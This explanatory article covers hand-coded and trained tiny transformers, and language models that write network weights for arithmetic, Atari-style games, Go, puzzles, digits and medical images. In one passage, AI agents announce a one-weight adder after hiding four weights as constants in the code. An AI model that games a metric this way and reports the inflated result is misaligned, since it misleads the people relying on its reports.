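Training then only has to find the radius A, the starting angle s and the step t. Another table, of 2 × 5 weights, prepares the digits for the attention layer, brings the MLP layer's result back into the running list of numbers and helps to score the ten possible answers.

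Zarechnev found some of these savings by looking at the trained weights. An earlier version placed the digits on an ellipse, but training made its two radii almost equal, with a ratio of 1.005, so one radius was enough. One row of a table in the attention layer was close to zero after training, so Zarechnev removed it.

Reading the trained weights did not always predict which changes would work. Tying two of the tables worked even though they looked quite different from each other after training. Sharing one set of weights among three normalisation steps, which rescale the running list of numbers, failed when the list had six entries but worked when it had five. Zarechnev concluded that nobody could plan the whole path in advance and that every assumption had to be retested at each size. Reading the weights was useful for finding changes to try, and experiments showed which ones to keep.

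Contestants also changed the curriculum, which is the order of the training examples. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens in one random column in ten. The hardest sums, in which a carry runs through many columns, are therefore extremely rare in random data. Zarechnev's 74-weight network trained on 80 per cent carry-heavy sums at first, and their share fell steadily to zero between training steps 10,000 and 80,000.

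An earlier curriculum used 30 per cent hard sums and removed them once the network was doing well. At higher shares, tying their removal to accuracy caused a cycle in which accuracy fell, the hard sums returned, accuracy rose and the hard sums were removed again. Only about one in ten random starts led to a working 75-weight network under the earlier curriculum, compared with three out of three for a 74-weight network under the new one.

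Zarechnev describes this as an improvement in the success rate from about 10 to 100 per cent. If the true rate were still one in ten, three runs in a row would all succeed only one time in a thousand, so the curriculum almost certainly helped. But three runs can't show that it always works, because a method that worked half the time would still succeed three times in a row one time in eight. For the 57-weight network, Zarechnev lists only one random start that is known to work.

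Training the 57-weight network takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. For thousands of training steps, these small adders typically get many digits right but almost no complete sums, and then they improve abruptly. Unlike in the parity task, a partly correct method reduces the loss, because each correct digit lowers it.

### What the gap measures

Zarechnev calls the difference between the smallest hand-coded and trained networks the "discoverability gap" and attributes it to gradient descent starting without the solution. The trained network's 57 weights are about 1.4 times as many as in a hand-coded adder with 40, nearly six times as many as in the 10-weight entry, and more than eleven times as many as in Ganesan's 5-weight network. The ratio grew eightfold in 2026 because people and AI agents found ways to make hand-coded networks smaller, not because addition became harder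 to learn, and somebody may yet find ways to shrink trained networks too.

The gap also depends a lot on what counts as a weight. The 36-weight design has 95 nonzero weights. The count of 36 leaves out weights that only copy a number and counts each repeated value once. In the code for *TinyAdder*, alexlitz also gives a 9-parameter version, which fills its tables from nine distinct numbers, and admits that it stretches the rules. The difference between 9 and the original 36 comes mostly from how the weights are counted.

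AdderBoard doesn't count fixed position codes as weights, which helps both categories. In the 57-weight network, fixed numbers such as 3.5 and 0.15 define a spiral that marks each digit's position. An earlier version learned four such numbers, so fixing them saved four weights. A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, counts frozen weights and most other numbers stored with the model, though it also counts shared weights only once.

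In the session after the 5-weight design, Ganesan's agents announced a network with a single weight after two and a half minutes, but they had moved the other four weights into the program as constants. A stricter count, which included constants that act as weights, brought the total back to 5. Counting weights also ignores their precision, although a 64-bit weight can hold much more information than a 32-bit one.

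A fairer test of learning would train a hand-coded architecture from random weights. ks2048 (2026), in the Hacker News discussion *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, asked whether anyone had tried this with the 36-weight design. Nobody replied with a result. The design's builder, alexlitz, doubted that gradient descent could find those weights, because the design needs 64-bit numbers, which hardly anyone uses for training, and its very large output scores would probably make training unstable.

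The closest experiment used a different structure. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, worked out by hand that about ten weights should be nearly enough. The design replaces attention with a convolution that combines three neighbouring positions with weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, much like the powers of ten in the 36-weight adder. Liu expected such unequal weights to be hard to learn and some neurons to get stuck at zero, so Liu trained a larger network with 181 weights. It learned to add, and its convolution weights had a ratio of roughly 1 : 10 : 100. Gradient descent can therefore learn the hand-written design's weighting by powers of ten, at least when the structure makes that easy and the network has extra weights.

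A participant in the forum discussion wondered whether a large team of clever people could write a leading language model by hand with 45 times fewer weights (1,644 divided by 36). alexlitz replied that somebody had already trained an adder with 311 weights, which reduced the ratio to less than 9. He also expected the savings to grow more slowly in a larger network, where many computations have to share the same parts without interfering. A more basic problem is that nobody has a method for writing good prose that they could translate into weights, as alexlitz did with addition.

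A network can also pass the test without being able to add numbers in general. A participant in the same discussion gave the 311-weight network the sum 12,345,678,900 + 1, whose first number has 11 digits, and got 96,913,456,789. The 36-weight design depends on the input format alexlitz chose, because it relies on markers exactly 11 positions apart.

### A learned method that no programmer would choose

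Training can also find a method that differs from anything a programmer would write for the same task. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the clock-arithmetic network described earlier adds numbers on a dial of 113. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) repeats the set-up, with one transformer layer, a list of 128 numbers at each position, four attention heads and 512 neurons in the MLP layer. This network has well over 200,000 weights, while a table of every possible sum would have 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

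Once it has combined the two inputs, a and b, as angles, the network computes a score for every possible answer c. The score is made up of terms like

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for several whole numbers k. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For a = 60 and b = 70, the correct answer is 17, because 130 − 17 = 113, which is exactly one turn when k = 1. Every term then reaches its maximum of 1, and no other answer scores as high.

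Angles start again after a full turn, so the network never has to check whether the sum is too large, although this method looks roundabout beside the one line of code that does the same job. A method that is short in Python can be awkward in a network built from multiplications and additions, and vice versa. The network found a general rule from examples. It trained on only 30 per cent of the pairs and could answer the rest, which a table of the training examples could not do.

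*Understanding Addition in Transformers* finds that a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary addition works on each digit in a separate stream and uses different procedures for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. The 36-weight design instead treats all digits alike and keeps the sum in one place.

Small trained networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, and a substantial effort to understand one with 432 weights has failed. Someone who can explain a hand-coded adder with 36 weights therefore may not be able to explain a small trained network.

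### Turning programs into weights

Several researchers have developed more general ways to set weights without training. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand so that it could act as a simple computer. Its input contains both the instructions and the memory, and each output becomes the next input. Papailiopoulos, a co-author, later described setting weights by hand as painful even for small circuits.

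Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, automates this work by translating programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. It is mainly meant to give researchers networks whose workings they already know, so that they can check whether their tools find the right explanation. *ALTA* describes a later language and compiler for studying which solutions transformers can represent and which they can learn.

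In March 2026, the company Percepta described a way to run programs inside a transformer (Tzamos, 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*). The compiled weights contain an interpreter, a program that reads and carries out the instructions of other programs, so the transformer can run different programs without new weights. According to *The Internalization of Computation*, the network has 7 layers, 18 attention heads and a list of 36 numbers at each position.

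To run a program, the network has to fetch values it stored earlier. austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, explains that each head works with pairs of numbers and that the stored addresses lie on a parabola. One way to do this is to store address k as the pair (2k, −k²). To look up address q, the head multiplies the first number by q and adds the second:

score = 2kq − k² = q² − (q − k)²

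The score is highest when k equals q. For q = 3, addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8, so the head picks address 3. Several AdderBoard entries use a similar parabola to choose a digit. Percepta's innovation is a faster search. Ordinary attention compares the request with every stored position, but the shape of the curve allows a search in which the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the number of positions. Searching a million positions takes about 20 comparisons rather than a million, which matters because a program may run for millions of steps. Hobbyists have applied the idea to other machines. For example, dbreunig's *nesformer* compiles the processor of the NES games console into the weights of a standard Qwen3.5 language model.

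All these compilers need a person to write the program. Language models can now write it too, and they have also written networks that play games. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write transformers, without any training, for 13 tasks inspired by AdderBoard, including multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor. Claude Opus 5.5 tried each task twice, and all 26 networks answered 2,000 new test examples correctly.

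The model usually wrote a correct network early on and spent most of its time making it smaller. Its smallest correct networks had a median of 166 weights. The weaker models also wrote correct networks but were much worse at shrinking them, with medians of 41,600 weights for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Mehta and colleagues found that Opus mostly translated algorithms people already knew. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces the numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two. For example, 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4, so the answer is 4. Three neurons carry out one step, and the network repeats it 1,000 times, so a network with few weights can still do a lot of computation.

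These networks were also readable in the sense that a new session of Opus could rebuild each one from a description of at most 200 words. All the rebuilt networks were fully accurate and had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the originals. Networks built without the description had about 2,000 times as many. The descriptions therefore captured what made the originals small as well as what they did. But Opus already knows these algorithms, so a description that is enough for Opus may not be enough for a person.

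### When ordinary code is enough

These networks aren't worth building just to add two numbers, because every computer processor has an addition instruction that is exact and takes almost no compute. Even a neural network needs only one neuron with two weights of 1 if it receives each number as a single value. AdderBoard is difficult because the network receives a string of separate digits and has to produce another.

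An adder made of weights might be useful inside a language model, which receives numbers in a similar form. A language model can call an external calculator, but it has to write the request, wait for the result and read it back as text. In the forum discussion, one participant argued that a built-in circuit would be more efficient, because it could work during the model's normal computation and pass its result directly to other parts of the network. Another asked whether engineers could place such a circuit in a model before training. The reply was that they would probably have to freeze its weights, since gradient descent might otherwise overwrite them, and that the rest of the model would still have to learn to use it.

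In *Weight-Space Micromachines*, Papailiopoulos (2026) connected a calculator circuit, which Claude Code wrote directly as weights, to small language models that had already been trained and whose own weights stayed fixed. The circuit remains off until a problem requires it. It raised accuracy on multiplications of four- and five-digit numbers from near zero to 100 per cent. This compares the models with and without the circuit, so it doesn't show that the circuit is better than calling an ordinary calculator. For a single multiplication, the choice between the circuit and an ordinary calculator may not matter much. A built-in circuit is more useful when the model needs many small exact results during its own computation, where stopping each time to call another program would be slow.

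## Game-playing networks written by language models

Writing weights for a game is harder than writing them for arithmetic, because the language model also has to come up with a strategy. On 2 November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had written networks that play small video games and the board game Go. In their blog post, which introduced the term weight-space programming, they reported that some of these networks beat ones they had trained for hundreds of millions of game steps. They predicted that language models that set weights by reasoning about them would soon replace optimisers such as Adam, which use short fixed formulas to turn gradients into weight changes.

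Parts of this idea are decades old. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, cites KBANN, a 1994 method that turned written rules into a network's structure and starting weights. In a fast weight programmer, which dates from 1992, one network produces the weights of another, but as *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) explains, gradient descent first has to train the network that produces them. Astra is a general-purpose language model that worked from a description and the source code of each game.

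### Three miniature Atari games

The video games come from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10 × 10 grid. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom row to keep a ball in play and scores a point for every brick the ball breaks. In Asterix, the player collects treasure and avoids enemies. In Seaquest, which has more rules, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out.

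The network receives 600 numbers, one for each of six kinds of object in each of the 100 cells. Each number is 1 if that object is in that cell and 0 otherwise. The network then has two layers of 32 neurons each, followed by six outputs, one for each possible action. It has 20,486 weights in total, and Astra had to give all of them in a single reply. Astra could not run code, play the game or see how its network performed.

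Takehi and colleagues compared the results with networks of the same architecture that they had trained with PPO. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, and Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, list the scores:

| Game | Written by Astra | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
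| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |

The written networks outscored PPO in all three games when PPO was trained for 100 million steps. After 500 million steps, PPO scored slightly higher in Asterix and clearly higher in Seaquest, but still far lower in Breakout. The written networks' scores are averages over 1,000 games, so luck in individual games has little effect on them. But Astra wrote only one network per game, so the scores don't show how much its networks vary between attempts.

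### How the written Breakout network plays

Only 815 of the Breakout network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 neurons in its first layer do anything. Two of them detect which way the ball is moving. The other four compute the column where the ball will land, accounting for any bounces off the side walls. The second layer compares this column with the paddle's position and moves the paddle towards that column.

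A few neurons are enough because the ball's path is regular. The ball moves diagonally, so if it is falling to the right from column 2, five rows above the paddle, it lands in column 7. A designer can work out the landing column for every cell in advance and store it as that cell's weight in a neuron. The ball is in only one cell at a time, so only that cell's weight contributes to the sum, and the neuron produces the landing column without calculating a path.

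The weights leading into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, which makes its neurons act like switches. For example, a neuron might multiply the distance from the paddle to the landing column by 1,000 and turn negative results into zero. It then outputs at least 1,000 if the ball will land to the right of the paddle, and 0 otherwise. In a network trained with PPO, which Goworek and colleagues examined for comparison, nearly all the weights were nonzero. Half of them were smaller than about 0.08, and none was as large as 9.

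Nothing in the written network connects the bricks to the paddle's movements. The network scores highly by keeping the ball in play for a long time, without aiming it.

### Repeating the experiment

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. Astra wrote three new Breakout networks, which scored 514, 550 and 307. Its Asterix networks averaged 66, somewhat better than the original, but its Seaquest networks averaged 26, about half the original score. Claude Opus 5.5 could also write working networks, but it often used its whole output limit on reasoning before writing any weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with downloadable weights, wrote Breakout networks that scored between 19 and 68.

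Breakout is a famous game, so Astra might have reproduced a network from its training data. To test this, the researchers asked for networks for two versions of the game they had made, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's new networks averaged 515 points on both. Its network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them, so a memorised network for standard Breakout would not have worked. Astra could still have used a general strategy from its training data, but it must have worked out new weights.

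The researchers also had language models turn the weights back into code. They gave Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a Breakout network's weights and architecture, along with the game's rules, and asked each to write a Python program that plays the same way. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Astra finished in about four minutes and Opus in about six. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested.

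Decompiling even worked when the models were not told that the network played a game. They inferred from the weights that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus identified the ball and the paddle. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that could not write a strong Breakout network, also decompiled Astra's network perfectly. The programs that Astra and Opus extracted from much weaker written networks also reproduced those networks' mistakes.

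This is very close to what Olah hoped for when he compared interpretability to running a compiler backwards. However, these networks were easy to decompile because a language model had written them according to a plan. Networks trained by gradient descent were much harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games not in the original post and gave Astra the roughly 17,000 weights of each network but no tools.

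In one game, based on Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine holes, and the player hits a mole by standing on its hole and choosing to do nothing. Astra identified the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it inferred that stepping on a mole was enough to hit it. In another game, the player is a falling asteroid that has to dodge bullets from a spaceship. Astra detected the moving hazards but never identified the ship as their source.

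Colouring each board cell by the size of its first-layer weights shows most of what Astra got right, without a language model. A weight changes during training only if its input is sometimes active, so the larger weights show where each kind of object appeared, such as the paddle's row or the nine holes. The rules that Astra missed matter more to anyone who wants to extract a network's strategy and rebuild it in a better form.

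### Stronger opponents for the written networks

The Breakout result, 517 points against 25, may overstate the advantage over gradient descent. Breakout starts with a wall of 30 bricks, so a network that averages 25 points doesn't usually clear even the first wall. Goworek and colleagues think the PPO runs were probably poorly tuned, and they cite a 2024 study in which a tuned version of PPO reached 679 points on MinAtar Breakout. That study may have used a different set-up and scoring method, so 679 and 517 are not directly comparable, but the result makes it hard to argue that Astra found something in Breakout that PPO can't learn.

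Maier notes that a comparison with ordinary code is also missing. Astra devised a strategy and then translated it into weights, so the obvious alternative was to write the same strategy as a program. Goworek and colleagues gave several language models the same prompt, except that it asked for a Python program instead of weights. The table shows the average scores of the programs and networks, and each model's release month.

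| Model | Breakout program | Breakout network | Asterix program | Asterix network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 | 3 | 32 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 580 | 31 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 79 | 31 | 301 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 626 | 112 | 74 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 696 | 457 | 127 | 66 |

Every model's programs did better than its networks. Opus 5.5's Breakout average of 112 counts two failed attempts as zero, but even its one finished network scored 336, about half its program's score. The best programs also beat the PPO networks in all three games, including Seaquest, where a program by Opus 5.5 scored 180 against 89 for PPO. Each program score comes from a single attempt, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences here are not small.

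The table also suggests that the new ability in September 2026 was expressing a strategy in weights while keeping much of its strength. In July, models could already write a strong strategy for at least one of the games, but they lost nearly all of its strength when they had to express it in weights. Astra kept between half and two-thirds. Goworek and colleagues suspect that this ability is a by-product of training on long coding tasks, though only the companies that train the models could confirm this.

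There was therefore no reason to use a network to play these games. A written network might be useful for a task that nobody can solve with a short program, but when Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network did far worse than a trained one.

### A written network for Go

Go is a better test, because no short list of rules is enough to play it well. Takehi and colleagues used a 9 × 9 board, smaller than the standard 19 × 19. Astra's network had about 1.5 million weights, far too many to type out, so Astra wrote Python code to set them. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, complains that the summary of the original work hides such differences. A reader could easily think that Astra always worked directly on the weights, when in some experiments it wrote programs to set them.

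The strategy Astra built into the weights uses concepts familiar to Go players. The network counts each group's liberties, which are the empty points next to it. A group with only one liberty is in atari, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. The network also looks for eyes, which are empty points that a group surrounds. Eyes can make a group impossible to capture.

In one version of the experiment, Astra was allowed no forward passes, so it had to submit its network without ever running it. In another, it was allowed 50 forward passes. *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) reports that Astra played practice games, analysed its losses and edited the weights. The table gives the share of games that each version won against networks trained with PPO.

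| Opponent | No forward passes | 50 forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
| PPO network of the same size | 26–43% | 70–79% |

Without testing, the written network was barely better than the small trained networks and clearly worse than the large one, which had learned from 20.5 million games. After the 50 forward passes of testing, it outperformed the large network. If the result holds up, a language model that can identify why its network loses can learn a lot from very few trials, while PPO needs millions.

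However, Astra wrote only one network for each version, so part of the improvement may be luck. None of the networks looked ahead at possible moves, as strong Go programs do, and Takehi and colleagues did not test them against an established Go program. They also did not compare the network with the same rules in ordinary code. The PPO networks started with no knowledge of Go, while Astra had presumably been trained on a lot of text about it. Toumbourou studied the finished network and found that it resembled systems from before deep learning, when engineers designed the features themselves.

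### Games that nobody had published

Lehmann used 20 unpublished games so that the language models could not benefit from familiarity with them. In each game, the player solves puzzles on a coloured 64 × 64 grid. Each has 6 to 12 levels and ten visual styles, which change features such as the colours and how objects are drawn. The language models received each game's source code with about half of the levels and styles removed. They had to produce a player for the missing levels and could correct it up to three times after receiving its results on the levels they had been given.

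In the main experiment, the models set the 57,289 weights of a network whose architecture Lehmann had fixed. One part of the network repeats the same calculation 128 times before each move, so a model can use it for step-by-step work such as tracing a path through a maze. In another experiment, the models could also design the architecture. The table shows results for Astra, the best of the nine models, and for two kinds of trained network.

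| Player | Share of attempts at unseen levels solved |
|---|---|
| Python program by Astra | 100% |
| Astra's own architecture, weights written by Astra | 90% |
| Fixed architecture, weights written by Astra | 56% |
| Fixed architecture, weights trained on the known levels | 11% |
| Astra's own architecture, weights trained from scratch | 1% |

The weights written by language models thus solved about five times as many unseen levels as weights trained on the levels the language models had seen. The trained networks learned by imitating a program that finds the shortest solution. They solved 95 per cent of their training levels, so they had learned those levels without learning the rules behind them. When Lehmann also trained the network on the unseen levels, it solved 90 per cent of them. The architecture could therefore represent good play, and the difficulty was finding weights that worked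 beyond the training levels.

The trained network's success rate also fell when only the drawing style changed, from 92 to 13 per cent on levels it had trained on. The success rate of the network Astra wrote fell by 1 percentage point.

Lehmann does not take this as evidence that writing weights is generally better than learning them. A language model that reads the source code can see that a wall is still a wall when its colour changes. The trained networks had to infer such rules from 15 to 30 starting positions per game. Training on thousands of levels in many more styles might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows that having the rules of a task is valuable, and that writing weights is one way to put them into a network.

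Python programs again outperformed networks. Programs by the four strongest models solved 97 to 100 per cent of the unseen levels, while the networks with the fixed architecture solved 33 to 56 per cent. These four models' networks solved 89 per cent of levels on easy games, 40 per cent on medium ones, 27 per cent on hard ones and none on the single very hard one. Their programs solved more than 95 per cent at every difficulty. Whenever a model's first network for a game solved at least half of the unseen levels, its first program for that game did too. Understanding a game well enough to program it seems necessary for writing a good network, but it isn't sufficient.

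Networks did much better when the language models designed the architecture, but these were really programs in the form of networks. In the four strongest models' networks, 93 per cent of the weights were exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. Many of the calculations were plain logic. For example, if 1 means true and 0 means false, multiplying two numbers gives 1 only when both are true. Lehmann also asked for Python programs under similar restrictions, such as a fixed number of repetitions in every loop. These programs solved 91 per cent of the unseen levels, compared with 79 per cent for the networks. The networks were also slower, taking 36 milliseconds per move on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.8 for an unrestricted Python program.

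The networks looked like programs partly because Lehmann told the models not to fit weights to data or search for good values. A language model without these restrictions might write something closer to a trained network.

### Written weights and further training

One reason to write a network instead of a program is that gradient descent could improve the network later. A language model could supply a good starting point, and training could add what was missing. Lehmann tested this combination in several ways, and it failed each time.

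In one test, Lehmann took the architectures that Astra had designed for the games and trained them from random starting weights. They solved 89 per cent of the unseen levels with Astra's weights, but 1 per cent after training from scratch. In many of them, the random starting weights gave a gradient of zero, which gave no direction in which to change the weights. This happens easily with switches, because a small change in a weight usually leaves a switch in the same position. In other architectures, the weights grew out of control. Each training run lasted at most six hours, so a longer run or a different method might do better.

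Lehmann points out that the same thing happens in the Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A very small network can follow the rules exactly if somebody sets its weights by hand, but networks of that size rarely learn the rules.

Starting from the written weights did not help either. Lehmann used PPO to continue training 18 written networks with the fixed architecture, which solved 51 per cent of the unseen levels on average. The first update removed most of their skill, and at the first measurement, after 16,000 game steps, they solved 4 per cent. By then PPO had changed the weights by only about one part in 10,000, and random changes of the same size did as much damage. The networks were so fragile that PPO did not have to change the weights in a particularly bad direction to make them fail.

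Changing the weights by one part in ten million reduced success from 51 to 31 per cent. Most of this loss came from changes to weights that were supposed to be exactly zero. A trained network works despite a little noise in all its weights, but a written network may depend on thousands of connections carrying no signal at all.

When asked for sturdier networks, Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote weights that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise. But PPO's first update to these networks was also 10 to 100 times larger, and they again lost most of their success. Smaller training steps did less harm. After training with the gentlest method, the ordinary written networks still solved 22 to 25 per cent of the unseen levels, about half as many as before.

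These games are hard for PPO because a player gets a reward only for completing a level. Only three or four of the games contributed much to this result, since the written networks hardly worked on the others. In a game with frequent rewards, or with examples of good moves to imitate, training might improve a written network instead of destroying it.

### Writing compared with repairing and compressing

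Writing a small network from scratch may be the easiest part of weight-space programming. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five language models on up to 42 tasks, using networks with about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, and the score drops if an edit damages the network's other abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.86 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 on the six tasks that involved writing a network. They averaged only 0.57 and 0.40 on repairing faulty networks, and Sol's average leaves out four tasks on which the other models did badly.

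All five models scored below 0.25 on compression, where they had to shrink a trained network or reduce the compute it needed, without using any data. Some runs scored zero because an automatic check flagged them as possible cheating and nobody had yet reviewed them, so the true scores may be higher. Even so, the result weakens the hope that a language model could read a trained network and write a smaller one that does the same job. The models can write compact networks when they choose the strategy, but they can't yet do much to compress a strategy that gradient descent has spread across all the weights.

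## Hand-written networks for images and science questions

People know exactly how to add, and a language model can work out where a falling ball will land. But although almost anyone can recognise a handwritten 9, nobody can state a rule that covers all the ways people write one, least of all in terms of pixel brightness. Factual questions are difficult because there are a great many facts, even though each may be easy to state.

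### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

Years before language models could write weights, researchers at OpenAI worked out how part of a trained image-recognition network operates and rebuilt that part by hand. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, although the network was trained only to sort photographs into categories. The researchers describe finding curves in natural images as an arguably unsolved problem for classical computer vision, in which engineers write the rules. One of them labelled more than 800 images by hand, and some that he had labelled as having no curve contained a faint one that one of the neurons had responded to.

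The network builds these detectors in stages. Neurons in the first layers respond to edges at particular angles, and later layers combine the edges into lines and the lines into curves. A neuron that detects a larger shape gives positive weights to smaller detectors aligned with it. For an arch, these would detect a rising line on the left, a level one at the top and a falling one on the right. Detectors for other orientations use the same pattern, rotated. Rohin Shah estimates in an Alignment Newsletter summary that this symmetry reduces what has to be understood by a factor of about 50.

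In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this explanation to build their own curve detectors. Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. According to Shah, the network has around 50,000 weights, and its author set them without looking at the trained network's weights. The researchers then showed drawn curves to both networks, and the hand-written neurons responded roughly as the trained ones did over a range of sizes and orientations. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes this as evidence that the researchers correctly identified how the circuit works.

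However, Shah notes that the hand-written detectors could not cope with varied colours and textures, while the trained ones could. Drawn curves differ in a few known ways, but a curve in a photograph may be half in shadow or set against a patterned background. The researchers had captured the circuit's main idea but not everything that made it work on real images. The trained detectors had flaws too, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could greatly alter their response.

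The researchers expected to understand the curve neurons in a week but spent months on them. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and Olah's team said in 2020 that it understood about 3,000 of them quite well. The experiment supports the claim that people can extract an algorithm from a trained network, but not that writing the algorithm out again gives a better network, since the copy handled fewer images than the original.

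### Handwritten digits

Goworek and colleagues tested whether GPT-6 Astra could write a network for a task that isn't defined by a short program. They chose MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network had two layers of 32 neurons, like the game-playing networks, and about 26,500 weights. Astra had to write the weights in a single reply, without tools and without seeing any of the images.

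| Method | Test digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% |
| Weights written by Astra, average of three networks | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Same architecture, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra designed all three networks in the same way. The first layer detects ink in certain regions, as well as features such as strokes, bars and the insides of loops. The second layer compares the result with several imagined ways of writing each digit. The networks recognised 74 to 86 per cent of the 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23 per cent of the 9s.

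When asked for networks that recognise digits turned on their side, Astra wrote new ones that averaged 49.4 per cent, while a network written for upright digits got only 12 per cent of the turned digits right. Astra was therefore not reproducing a network from its training data. It has some usable information about what digits look like, but this is much less precise than what the images provide. The method that scored 82 per cent averages the training images of each digit, then chooses the digit whose average is most like the new image. It is at least as readable as Astra's networks, and it did much better because it used data.

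Toumbourou gave a language model more help. Claude Fable 5.2 had 50 attempts to write code that set the 5,994 weights of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image. After each attempt, it received its network's results on 10,000 training images, including a table of which digits the network had mistaken for which. The rules forbade it to fit weights to data or to search for good values automatically. In three runs, the final networks recognised 91.3, 88.3 and 91.2 per cent of the test digits.

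In the best run, Claude began with filters for lines at four angles and hand-drawn templates of the digits. This classifier was about 71 per cent accurate. Adding detectors for features such as corners raised accuracy to 83 per cent by step 18. Claude also used 22 of its 50 steps to measure properties of the training images. When it rebuilt the classifier from these measurements at step 31, accuracy reached 89 per cent, and further adjustments raised it to 91.3 per cent.

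All three runs used log-odds, a classic way to turn measurements into weights. If a loop near the top appears in 80 per cent of 9s and 10 per cent of other digits, it is eight times as common in 9s, so the network adds the logarithm of 8, about 2.1, to the score for 9 whenever it detects one. Each feature contributes to the scores in this way, and the network picks the digit with the highest total.

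By the end, Claude was therefore learning from labelled images, but through a table of errors instead of a gradient. The result, like the Go network, reminded Toumbourou of the 1990s, when engineers had to start again for every new problem. Fable's networks did about as well as the same architecture after 50 steps of ordinary training. But each step takes a fraction of a second on such a small network, and ordinary training can continue past 50 steps.

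### Medical images

Labelled medical images are expensive because radiologists have to label them, but textbooks describe what many diseases look like. A language model that could turn these descriptions into network weights might produce a classifier without any labelled images. Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on seven tasks.

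They used a network with between 591 and 6,974 weights, depending on the task, and designed it so that every weight would have a direct meaning. Ten filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, slide over a 28 × 28 image and respond to things like edges or a certain shade of grey. The network averages each filter's responses over blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, which leaves a 7 × 7 grid. It then scores each possible diagnosis:

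score = sum over all filters and grid cells of (weight × response) + bias

Pneumonia makes parts of the lungs look cloudy on an X-ray, so someone writing the network by hand can give positive weights to bright areas where the lungs should be. The bias is a fixed number, independent of the image, that makes a diagnosis more or less likely.

Each language model wrote three networks per task, writing each one in a single reply without seeing any images. The table shows their average AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen image with a condition higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The trained networks have the same architecture as the written ones. The last column shows MedSigLIP, a medical model with about 400 million weights that matches images to text descriptions. It received no labelled images for these tasks.

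| Task | Written by Opus | Written by Astra | Trained on 256 labels | Trained on all labels | MedSigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 findings on chest X-rays | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.654 | 0.665 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 0.822 | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.934 | 0.273 |
| Breast cancer on ultrasound | 0.670 | 0.677 | 0.820 | 0.841 | 0.643 |
| Organs on CT, from above or below | 0.782 | 0.763 | 0.896 | 0.982 | 0.656 |
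| Organs on CT, from the front | 0.731 | 0.712 | 0.908 | 0.983 | 0.673 |
| Organs on CT, from the side | 0.759 | 0.721 | 0.875 | 0.957 | 0.618 |
| Direction of the uterus on MRI | 0.764 | 0.136 | – | 0.996 | 0.818 |

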